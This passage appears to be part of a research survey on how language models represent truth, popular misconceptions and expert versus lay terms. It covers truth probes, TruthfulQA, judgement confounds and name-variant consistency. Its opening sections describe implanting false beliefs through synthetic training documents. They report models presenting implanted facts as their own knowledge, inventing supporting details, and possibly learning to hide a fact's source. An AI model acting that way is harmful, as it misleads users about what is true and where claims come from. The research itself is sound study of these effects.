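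When the researchers asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and recognised the documents as false. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated many of the documents as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its answers. This is the clearest evidence that recognising a source is separate from remembering it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that either the model doesn't apply its ability to spot false documents during training, or it does and learns the claim anyway.

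A different kind of frame did prevent learning. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) listed the false facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the prompt after training, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that training changed a role-playing part of the model rather than its normal way of answering. A simpler explanation may be that the model didn't need to memorise the facts because it could copy them from the prompt. However, the longer warning also summarised the false facts and did not prevent learning.

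The conversational format also seems to have mattered. An instruction to pretend at the top of an ordinary document weakened the implanted beliefs but didn't prevent them all. A model may therefore keep a falsehood separate from what it believes if it learns the falsehood as something to say in a role. This differs from learning the falsehood with a note about its source, and people who post folk beliefs on the web seldom ask readers to pretend.

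Slocum and colleagues also varied how credible the documents looked. One version replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known ones, another used fictional but believable names, and a third had no affiliations. These changes made no real difference to how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical terms with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, mostly on one where the model was given detailed accounts of the true and false versions and had to choose the more likely one.

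That last result bears directly on expert and lay wording, but it is weak evidence. The accounts in the test were highly technical, so a model trained on everyday wording may have been less able to connect them with what it had learned. The plainer documents also tended to be more generic. The finding about names is compatible with the idea that models learn which sources to trust, because every document within a version supported the same false claim and the test never set a credible source against a doubtful one. It shows only that a reputable name adds little when 40,000 documents already support the same claim.

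### What implanted facts look like inside

A model could repeat a falsehood and still represent it differently from the rest of its knowledge. To test this, Slocum and colleagues fitted a truth probe on ordinary true and false answers, then applied it to questions about the false claims that the documents had implanted. For most kinds of claim, the probe usually classified the implanted version as true and the real fact as false.

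They then made it easier for the probe to find a difference. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. They included true implanted facts to keep the probe from simply detecting recent or synthetic material. The probe identified most of the falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

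The probe may have detected a trace of the documents. When Slocum and colleagues broke it down into more interpretable features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal or conventional a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this difference. If they are right, the documents' tone affected how the model represented the facts in them. This is the closest result in these experiments to a memory of the source, and the tone came from the way the model that generated the documents tends to write.

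The models' own reports add little evidence. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned some false information and asked what it was. Models given the simplest form of training sometimes named the implanted topic, but they named it about as often when told the recent information was true. The topic had become prominent in the model, but there was no sign that the model had marked it as false.

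Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used another way of reading a model's internal state in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*. They wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand facts, putting each document's fact in the tag before it, then tested the model on false facts it had never seen. On simple questions, models trained on more facts believed new ones more often. The share of answers that acted on the tagged fact without attributing it to the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

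To check whether the model still registered these facts as false, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state from the middle of the model into words:

word scores = W · norm(J h)

Here h is the hidden state, and the matrix J estimates how a small change in h would change the model's final hidden state. The function norm rescales the result, and W is the model's own last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model processed an answer.

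In the original model, the falsity words came up much more with a false fact in the tag than with no fact. A model trained on documents about one false fact showed little sign of these words for that fact but still showed them for other falsehoods. In the model trained to believe its prompt, new false facts in the tag looked much like true ones. When the researchers put the same kind of statement in the prompt without the tag, the falsity words became stronger again but stayed below the original model's level. The signal therefore depends on how the statement is presented as well as on its content.

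A low reading does not prove belief, because Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens on the original model, and it could miss a sense of falsity that training had moved elsewhere. The model's behaviour was also less firm than the readings suggest. When a user insisted that reliable sources said the opposite, the model trained on its prompt gave up the false fact more often than models trained on documents about that fact alone. The researchers also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt as its source, but they warn that this could teach it to hide the source without believing the fact more deeply.

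Before any of this training, when the original model went along with a tagged fact in its prompt, it almost always said where the fact had come from. The model can mention the source because it is visible in the prompt, whereas a fact stored in the weights has no visible location. Models trained on synthetic documents readily present implanted facts as their own knowledge and invent supporting details.

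Implanting facts this way can also make models worse at telling real things from invented ones more generally. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real and 24 fictional entities were real, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the word "real". Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of the original model's ability to separate the two groups. The model trained with facts in its prompt kept most of that ability.

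The synthetic documents about each of these implanted facts all agreed, and they were the last thing the model learned on the subject. A folk belief such as the knuckle claim competes with surveys, medical articles and corrections that were in the training data all along, so an ordinary model might show a strong falsity signal when it processes the claim. But the original Qwen model also showed a strong signal for false facts that researchers had just invented, which it could not have learned from any unreliable source. The signal requires only a conflict with what the model has learned elsewhere, so it could appear for the knuckle claim even if the model had kept no trace of the forums where the claim appeared.

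## Whether hidden states separate true statements from popular false ones

Falsehoods that researchers have just invented conflict with much of what a model has learned, but popular misconceptions conflict with less of it because many ordinary texts repeat them. A truth probe's success on errors that few people believe therefore does not by itself show that it can separate expert knowledge from folk belief. To do that, the probe has to rank popular falsehoods below truths that fewer people know.

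### A benchmark built from misconceptions

Researchers usually take such cases from *TruthfulQA*, whose questions come with both correct answers and answers that repeat a misconception. When Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2021, larger models were generally less truthful on it than smaller ones, though they did better on most other tests. A model that imitates human writing more closely may also reproduce more human mistakes. Most of the models in that study were of an earlier kind, trained only to predict text, without the training on people's ratings that chat models now receive.

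The benchmark has several weaknesses. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have read them in training. Joshi and colleagues noted that "no" is often the right answer. The false answers also tend to be popular beliefs that the true answers contradict, so the benchmark offers little comparison with obscure falsehoods or with truths that everyone accepts.

### Probes compared with the model's own judgement

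Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, fitted linear probes to 11 open models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (14 billion). They gave each model a question from *TruthfulQA* followed by a correct or an incorrect answer, and the probe classified the answer from the hidden state at the last token. The models did not write the answers themselves. No question appeared in both the training and the test data. The probes' AUCs ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B.

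For four of the models, the probe was compared with three measures taken from the model's output. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is true. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. The table gives each measure's AUC.

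| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The gap mostly disappeared on ordinary questions. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three datasets of school science, common sense and fact checking, and a simple classifier that used the hidden states scored 0.91 to 0.97. In the same comparison, P(True) scored 0.48 on *TruthfulQA*, even lower than in the table, while the classifier scored 0.93.

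The model often answers yes when asked whether the folk answer is true, but its hidden states separate that answer from the correct one. The hidden states therefore appear to encode that the folk answer is a misconception. Cho and colleagues explain the gap by noting that the model gives these wrong answers confidently, so any measure of its output reflects which answers it accepts rather than which are correct.

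Steering gave some support to this reading. Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered 56% of 617 held-out questions wrong. Pushing its hidden states towards the correct side of the probe's direction lowered the error rate to 52%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61%. Pushing them in random directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Five other models showed similar effects. The direction therefore influences what the models write, but Qwen got more than half of the questions wrong even after the strongest push.

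### Whether wording gives the answer away

The probes were trained on other questions from the same benchmark, so they could have learned something other than correctness that tends to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Cho and colleagues tested some versions of this explanation. A probe given only an answer's length had an AUC of 0.54, so length alone predicts very little. They also wrote five paraphrases of each answer. A probe still reached an AUC of 0.926 on paraphrases of answers to new questions, so it can't have relied on exact phrases.

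Paraphrasing still preserves other features, such as whether an answer is a denial. "Nothing happens" and "there is no effect" share few words, but both are denials, and the correct answer to a question built around a misconception is often a denial. Suppose that 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones are denials (both figures are invented), and that a classifier detects only denials. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, only the correct one is a denial 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The two answers tie 32% of the time, and each tie counts as half. The classifier therefore reaches an AUC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 without using any information about the subjects of the questions.

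The smallest GPT-2 is a reason to take this possibility seriously. The model's own classification of the answers was slightly worse than guessing, but the probe still reached 0.80. Such a small model may hold more knowledge about misconceptions than it can express, but recognising the manner of a correction requires much less knowledge. The separation was also easy to find. With 25 labelled answers, a classifier that only compares an answer's distance to the average correct answer and the average incorrect answer reached an AUC of 0.69 on this model. Training a classifier on the answers' words alone, without hidden states, would test this possibility. If that classifier matched the probe, the probe's score would no longer be evidence of inner knowledge.

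The probes transferred poorly to other data. When Cho and colleagues applied probes fitted only on *TruthfulQA* to the three datasets of ordinary questions, the average AUC for each of eight models was between 0.39 and 0.66. On HaluEval, which has a different format, the same probes scored 0.18 to 0.47. Probes fitted on HaluEval reached 0.99, so correct and incorrect answers in that dataset are detectably different, but along a direction almost unrelated to the one found on *TruthfulQA*.

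### The objection that probes read consensus

Even if a probe that seems to detect truth isn't detecting style, it may be detecting how commonly people hold a belief. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises this objection, which two groups raised in 2023 (Levinstein and Herrmann; Farquhar and colleagues).

Farquhar and colleagues aimed their version at Contrast Consistent Search, a method that looks for a truth direction without using labels. It takes a claim and its negation, gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋, and searches for the direction that minimises

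loss = (1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which stops the method from assigning 50% to everything. For the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a probe that tracks truth might give the claim 0.05 and its negation 0.95, for a loss of 0² + 0.05² = 0.0025. A probe that tracks popular opinion might give the reverse, which has the same loss, so the method can't distinguish between the two probes. Farquhar and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, and found in experiments that such methods fail to reveal a model's knowledge when truth isn't the most prominent feature of the text. In Cho and colleagues' comparison on *TruthfulQA*, this method scored between 0.54 and 0.85, below the labelled probe for every model.

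Truth labels help detect probes that track popularity instead of truth. On *TruthfulQA*, a probe that gave popular answers high scores would rank many misconceptions above the truth, and its AUC would fall below 0.5. But a probe trained on the benchmark's labels can learn to give unpopular answers high scores instead. If popular answers are usually wrong in both the training and test questions, this probe will do well on the test without detecting truth.

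A probe that had learned to treat popular answers as false should do worse than guessing on ordinary questions, where the popular answer is usually right. Mistral-7B's average of 0.39 fits that prediction, but the other seven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. This rule is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results by itself, though it may contribute to some.

Schouten and colleagues also tested how context affects probes in four models. They placed different kinds of text before a claim, including related premises, unrelated premises and strings of random characters. This text often changed the probe's output even when it was irrelevant to whether the claim was true. This makes it harder to treat a probe's score as a stable judgment that stays the same across conversations.

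### False associations that resemble recalled facts

People often mention knuckle cracking and arthritis together, even when they deny the connection, so a model may recall "arthritis" much as it recalls a fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hidden states can distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one that rests on this kind of association.

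The researchers had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as one about the city where Barack Obama was born. The model answered 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called an error associated if the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers, since the model had then relied on something it had learned about the subject. Their example is answering "Chicago" for Obama, who lived there but was born in Honolulu. They found 1,406 associated errors. The other 7,381, which they called unassociated, were closer to guesses about people or places that the model had learned little about.

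The researchers then trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers.

| What the detector used | AUC, associated errors | AUC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
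| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is true. Training the model to decline questions gave a similar result. After training on examples of unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, compared with only 33% for associated errors.

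Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects. Among the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up 29% of all mistakes. Among the least popular, they made up about 1%. Folk beliefs usually concern familiar things such as food, weather and the body, about which a model has many associations.

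Some of the similarity arises because the researchers defined associated errors by their dependence on the subject, but they also found it in parts of the computation that they didn't use to sort the errors. Few of these errors are likely to be folk beliefs, and an AUC of 0.69 means the hidden states still hold some information about correctness. But the result makes the scores on *TruthfulQA* more surprising. In this experiment, the model wrote the right and wrong answers itself, usually as short completions such as the name of a city, so a probe could learn little from their style. That difference may be one reason the AUCs were so much lower than on *TruthfulQA*.

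### Unusual wording, layers and tasks

A model that had stored the truth about a claim should recognise the claim in unfamiliar wording. To test this, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (*LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, 2025) altered true and false statements without changing their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, inverted the word order like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth. They fitted new probes to each altered set, so a low score couldn't come from using a probe fitted to different text.

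Across ten models and four datasets, the probes generally did worse as the text became less predictable to the model. On simple facts, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at an AUC of at least 0.96. The researchers summarised each decline as a slope, where a more negative number means a faster decline. For this model, the slope was −1.76 on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, but only −0.47 on *TruthfulQA*. Probes for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, declined faster on simple facts than those for any other model. The decline was also about as steep on the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly.

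These results don't contradict Cho and colleagues' success with paraphrases, which were probably ordinary English. Part of the decline on text full of typos may come from the model failing to understand the statements. That explanation fits the drop after translation less well, because the translated statements were about as predictable to the model as the originals. Sensitivity to wording is a practical problem for expert knowledge because people describe the same medical fact in many ways, and a probe that works on a textbook's wording may not work on theirs.

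A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of four models with about two to nine billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But when tested on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They had learned a property that indicated truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones. By the middle layers, a single direction separated true from false in both kinds of statement. This matters for folk beliefs because the expert position is often a negation, such as "cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis". A probe from an early layer could label that sentence false and the misconception true.

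Probes fitted on simple statements also did poorly on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements that require counting, such as the claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe fitted on these reached 0.82, but one fitted on a simpler version with two cities scored only 0.57 on them. When the researchers asked the model whether a statement was correct, the truth direction for simple facts was also nearly perpendicular to the one they found when the model merely read the statement. A user who asks about knuckle cracking may therefore put the model in a different state from a user who mentions it in passing.

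### Claims that are neither true nor false

A model may also have no basis for judging a claim. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* studied such cases by testing 16 models on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things. The statements covered cities, word meanings and the approved uses of medicines, and those about medicines are the most relevant to expert knowledge. One statement about invented things was "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia", in which neither the drug nor the disease exists.

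Probes built to classify statements as true or false often gave one of those labels with high confidence to statements that were neither, even after the researchers added a way to indicate uncertainty. A method with separate detectors for true, false and neither performed better and generalized better to new subjects. It also used every token in the statement instead of just the last one.

The directions for "true" and "false" were nearly independent. They scored 1.93 on a scale where 1 means that both lie on the same line, as exact opposites would, and 2 means that they are fully independent. A claim that scores low on truth therefore doesn't have to score high on falsehood. Pushing hidden states along the new method's "true" direction also raised the probability of correct words relative to random ones nearly three times as much as pushing along the ordinary difference of means.

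Invented drugs show how a model handles something unfamiliar, not how it handles a disputed claim. Many home remedies are well known, but nobody has studied them properly. A model's training data may include a lot of text about such a remedy, most of it favourable, and the results for invented drugs don't show whether the model's hidden states would then indicate "true" or "neither".

### What carries over between subjects

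Defenders of a general truth direction have good evidence that probes can transfer. Marks and Tegmark found that their directions worked across topics and sentence structures. Bao and colleagues found strong transfer to logical variations of a statement, but weaker transfer to complex question sets. Poulis and colleagues report that Junteng Liu and others (2024) found that probes trained on a single task failed on others, but that training on more than 40 datasets improved the results. In Poulis and colleagues' own experiments, a probe fitted only on one-step sums distinguished true from false statements about cities with an average AUC of 0.96, and did better when the prompt asked the model to judge the statement.

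Like Liu and others, Cho and colleagues obtained better transfer to a held-out dataset by training on several others together. The table shows the average AUCs for some of their models on the three ordinary datasets.

| Model | Probe trained on *TruthfulQA* alone | Probe trained on several datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
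| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

These gains suggest that the larger models contain some signal that is common across datasets, and that *TruthfulQA* alone is a poor guide to it. But the averages cover ordinary questions, so they don't show whether a probe trained without a list of misconceptions would detect a misconception, which is the more important test for folk belief.

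Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, came closer to that test by asking what the shared signal represents. A model usually endorses correct answers and rejects wrong ones, so a probe that seems to detect correctness may be detecting the model's judgement. Lu therefore looked at cases where the model misjudged the answer.

Lu had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer maths questions and questions about film actors eight times each. For each question with both right and wrong answers, he kept one of each, then asked the model in a separate step whether it believed the answer was correct. He excluded questions where either judgement was unsure. This gave four groups:

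| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | A | B |
| **Answer is wrong** | C | D |

A folk belief that the model has adopted would be in group C, and an expert claim that it rejects would be in group B. With μ standing for the average hidden state in a group, taken before the model gave its judgement, Lu calculated two directions:

judgement = [(μA − μB) + (μC − μD)] / 2

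correctness = [(μA − μC) + (μB − μD)] / 2

Each line compares two pairs of groups, and the groups within each pair differ in only one respect. Adding the two directions gives μA − μD, the difference between correct answers the model endorses and wrong answers it rejects. A probe trained mostly on these two kinds of answer therefore mixes the model's judgement with correctness.

Lu fitted the directions on maths and tested them on films, and vice versa, using only the answers in groups B and C. The judgement direction predicted the model's judgement in all eight tests, with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction was worse than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in all eight, with AUCs from 0.17 to 0.44. Even an ordinary difference of means, calculated from correctness labels alone, ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct ones that it rejected.

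The same directions gave the same pattern on MMLU and a version of *TruthfulQA* with two answers per question, although Lu hadn't fitted them on either. Across 16 tests, the judgement direction scored between 0.54 and 0.82, and the correctness direction between 0.21 and 0.49. The difference between the directions remained in nearly every case after adjusting for the answers' probability and length. So when the model accepts a misconception, a probe trained on other data would tend to score the misconception above the true answer.

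These conflicts are selected cases in which the model was confident, so the results don't show how often such a probe would be wrong in normal use. Lu also tested only simple linear directions, and a more flexible classifier might find a correctness signal that transfers.

Cho and colleagues' results show that hidden states contain more than the model's judgement. On *TruthfulQA*, their probes did far better than P(True), which measures that judgement, and a probe that read only the judgement couldn't have done so. But their probes had learned from the same benchmark, and Lu's correctness direction, which had not, failed on it. The two studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the part of the signal that outperforms the model's judgement on misconceptions does not transfer. That part could be knowledge about particular misconceptions or the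 style of the benchmark's answers.

### A test with four kinds of claim

To separate these explanations, researchers need a set of similarly worded claims in which truth and popularity vary independently, with popular and unpopular examples of both truths and falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues' statements about what historical figures believed come close, but people in past eras differ from lay communities today.

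The table gives one claim of each kind, with invented scores for four imaginary probes. A positive score means the probe labels the claim true.

| Claim | True? | Popular? | Reads truth | Reads popularity | Reads popularity backwards | Reads a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking cigarettes causes lung cancer | yes | yes | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Breathing silica dust causes lung scarring | yes | no | 2 | −2 | 2 | −0.5 |
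| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | no | yes | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Cracking your knuckles causes cataracts | no | no | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2.5 |

An ordinary dataset compares claims like those about smoking and cataracts. The probes that track truth, popularity, and a mixture of the two all rank these claims correctly. *TruthfulQA* compares claims more like those about silica and arthritis. The truth probe also ranks these correctly, but so does the probe that ranks less popular claims higher. Of the four probes, only the truth probe gets both comparisons right.

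Two differences summarise the whole table:

truth effect = average score of true claims − average score of false claims

popularity effect = average score of popular claims − average score of unpopular claims

The probe that reads truth has a truth effect of 4 and a popularity effect of 0. The two effects are 0 and 4 for the popularity reader, and 0 and −4 for the backward reader. The mixture has a truth effect of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a popularity effect of 1.5 − (−1.5) = 3. It contains information about truth, but popularity outweighs it, so the probe labels the knuckle claim true and the silica claim false. A real probe would probably also give a mixed result, and the relative size of the two effects would then be more informative than a single AUC.

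The set would need many claims of each kind, with the same range of lengths and share of technical words. Each claim should also appear in negated form, so that denials are as often false as true. Popularity needs its own measure, and a survey of what people believe could produce different results from a count of how often a claim appears in text. Researchers should fit the probe on unrelated facts, so that it can't learn the style of the test claims.

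Lu's findings make another comparison necessary, using only claims that the model endorses. If the model endorses both the silica claim and the knuckle claim, a probe that tracks the model's judgement will give them similar scores, while a probe that tracks truth will still score the silica claim higher.

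## How expert and lay words for the same thing are linked

The claims in that test would all have similar wording, but experts and laypeople often use different words. A cardiologist writes "myocardial infarction" where a patient writes "heart attack". Both terms mean that part of the heart muscle is dying because its blood supply has failed. If a model learns a correction worded with one term, its answers to questions that use the other may or may not change.

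A model could represent an expert term and its lay equivalent, such as "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack", as one concept, so that everything it learned under either name would be available under both. It could have two linked concepts, with some facts available under both names and others under only one. Or it could keep a separate set of facts for each name.

A fair test of whether a model links expert and lay words has to use pairs that name exactly the same thing, and such pairs are hard to find. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-drafted medical notes with the versions that clinicians finalised. When clinicians deleted a lay term, they added the clinical term that a dictionary pairs with it only about 1% of the time. Some of these swaps were close to exact, such as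 from "high blood pressure" to "hypertension". Others changed the meaning, such as from "flu shot" to "vaccine", which a model should treat differently.

### From pieces of words to a meaning

"Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" start out with little in common inside a model. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) explains that the usual way of splitting text into tokens keeps frequent words whole and breaks rare ones into pieces. "Heart" and "attack" are common enough to be single tokens in most models, while "infarction" probably becomes several fragments that mean little separately.

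The early layers then combine these fragments into a representation of the whole word, a process called detokenization. *From Tokens to Words* describes the result as a "soft" lexicon, because the model builds a word's representation from several vectors and may retrieve the same word at more than one layer. It also cites evidence that hidden states lose information about preceding tokens that belong to the same word or name, but keep information about preceding tokens when the current word is a single token. This suggests the model replaces the fragments with something closer to a meaning.

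In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) located this step by copying hidden states between paired runs. In Llama2-7B, it happens in two stages at layer 1. The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families, but the number of layers they took varied with how the model keeps track of word order. They took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, which Llama uses, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate code for each position.

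Assembling the names "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" doesn't connect them. A model could connect them later, in its middle layers. Much of the text that follows one name could also follow the other, so storing their common facts once would save capacity.

If a model used the same internal features for "heart" and the French "cœur", then quite different tokens could lead to one concept. Expert and lay English might work the same way, but that would be an inference from translation. A translator usually tries to keep the tone of the original, whereas the choice between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" gives a model information about the writer that helps it predict what comes next. Languages may also share features only partly, since Haller and colleagues found that truth probes did worse on French and Spanish translations even after refitting.

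### The same question under two names

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's answer depends on the name used in the question. They took pairs of names from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". The article's title served as the standard name. Each pair of questions asked for the same fact and differed only in the name. Pythia-12B answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when asked for that of Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms.

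Some redirects link a book to its author rather than linking two names for the same thing, so the researchers selected 33 suitable redirect categories by hand. They also removed any name that matched the label of something else in Wikidata, the database that supplied the facts. The finished dataset, RedirectQA, has 15,888 pairs covering 16 kinds of fact, such as birthplace and occupation.

A preliminary test of Pythia-12B on another set of 14,489 pairs, built in a similar way, gave these results:

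| | Right under the other name | Wrong under the other name |
|---|---|---|
| **Right under the standard name** | 4,285 | 2,821 |
| **Wrong under the standard name** | 608 | 6,775 |

In 3,429 pairs (23.7%), the model answered correctly under only one of the two names. When it answered correctly under the standard name, it failed under the other name 40% of the time.

These totals also give a rough test of separate stores. The model was right 49% of the time under standard names and 34% under the others. If success under one name had nothing to do with success under the other, the two would disagree in about 50% of pairs:

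0.49 × 0.66 + 0.51 × 0.34 ≈ 0.50

The actual rate was less than half of that, so the two names seem to lead to some of the same facts. However, some questions are easy to guess whichever name is used, and the answers to those would agree even if the names shared no facts.

In the main experiment, Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models on RedirectQA and found such flips in all of them. Changes in spelling, accents or punctuation had the least effect, and common errors such as misspellings had somewhat more. Alternative names and abbreviations had the largest effect, probably because they keep little of the original name. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Long versions of a name caused fewer flips, perhaps because they often contain parts of the familiar name.

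"Myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" have no words in common, so they resemble the alternative names. The abbreviation "MI" may be even harder to link, because the same letters can stand for Michigan.

The standard name sometimes produced worse answers than the other name. In the 608 pairs in the table's lower left, Pythia-12B's answer was correct only under the other name. For example, its answer for José García Castro's sport was baseball, but for Pepillo II, the same man, it was soccer, which is correct. Wikipedia's editors choose titles that readers will recognise, and these may not be the names that appear most often alongside a given fact in training text. Similarly, expert terms may elicit some medical facts less reliably than everyday ones.

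The study did not cover medicine, and technical names make up one of RedirectQA's smaller categories. The models it tested are no longer the strongest, and the only proprietary one was a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Larger models in several families tended to be more consistent, so flips may be rarer in current systems.

### Signs that names share facts

If a model stored facts separately for each name, its accuracy when a given name is used should depend only on how often that name appeared in training, however often the same thing appeared under other names. Nishida and colleagues tested this in models with public training data by counting how often each name appeared and how often the person or thing appeared under any name.

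The two counts tend to rise together, so the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly one count correlates with accuracy after controlling for the other. The table shows results for two of the ten models.

| Model | Name in the question | Frequency under all names | Frequency of this name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Standard | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | Other | 0.146 | 0.064 |
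| OLMo 2 32B | Standard | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Other | 0.065 | 0.114 |

The total number of mentions across all of a person's names mattered whichever name was used, but the count for the specific name mattered only when that name wasn't the standard one. Text about Pelé apparently helps a model answer questions about Edson Arantes do Nascimento, but how often the longer name appears also matters. This fits linked concepts better than a single shared concept or separate stores. The correlations are small, though, and facts about well-known people may simply be easier to guess.

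A model can share facts between two names without being able to report that the names mean the same thing. When asked questions such as whether NYT is an initialism for The New York Times, Pythia-12B recognised only 33% of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones. Its average accuracy was 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Stronger models can do better when given context. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built a database of 38 million facts by repeatedly questioning a language model. A simple version of this method would give New York City and The Big Apple separate entries. To avoid that, they showed the model each new name with the fact it came from and descriptions of similar entries, then asked whether the name matched any of those entries. Of the merges between different names that people checked, 91% were correct.

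The database can't show how much the model's answers would have differed between names, because the names were merged as facts were added. But the result suggests that the model has information about which names refer to the same thing, even if it doesn't always use it when answering a question.

### Brand names, generic names and word endings

Many drugs have both a generic name and a brand name, and patients often know them by the brand name. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), when models' answers mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, 16.5% of those to clinicians and 35.3% of those to patients used its brand name, Zoloft.

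In *Language Models Are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant and others (2024) swapped brand and generic drug names in medical questions to create a test set called RABBITS. Models scored lower after the swap. This could mean that a model knows less about a drug under one of its names, but the score could also fall because the model had memorised the original question. In that case, the result is little evidence of how the model stores facts about drugs.

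Many generic names also indicate the drug's class, because the World Health Organization standardises their endings. A name ending in "-cillin", for example, should belong to a penicillin-type antibiotic. Brand names, such as Amoxil for amoxicillin, generally don't follow this system.

In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on these endings. They combined invented stems with real endings to name fictitious drugs, such as "dimicillin", then asked ten models what each drug was. The models chose the definition implied by the ending more often for these names than for wholly invented words. Larger models were more prone to this in the multiple-choice test. Some models even treated "tablecillin" as a plausible medicine. On open-ended questions, models specialised in medicine were the most likely to accept an invented drug as real.

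The researchers then measured how much a model's response to a *real* drug depends on the ending. They compared the probability that it gave to the correct definition for the real name, for an invented stem with the real ending, and for a wholly invented name:

affix score = [p(invented stem, real ending) − p(wholly invented)] / [p(real name) − p(wholly invented)]

Suppose these probabilities are 0.7 for the invented stem with the real ending, 0.1 for the wholly invented name and 0.9 for the real one. The affix score is then (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so the ending alone produces three quarters of the real name's effect. A similar score measures the stem's effect, and any effect that neither part explains comes from knowledge tied to the whole name.

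For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the multiple-choice results for 653 real drugs were as follows:

| Main source of the response | Drugs | Correct definition ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Whole name | 115 | 88.2% |
| Ending | 120 | 86.6% |
| Stem | 11 | 71.8% |
| Mixed | 23 | 82.6% |
| No reliable difference from an invented name | 384 | 23.8% |

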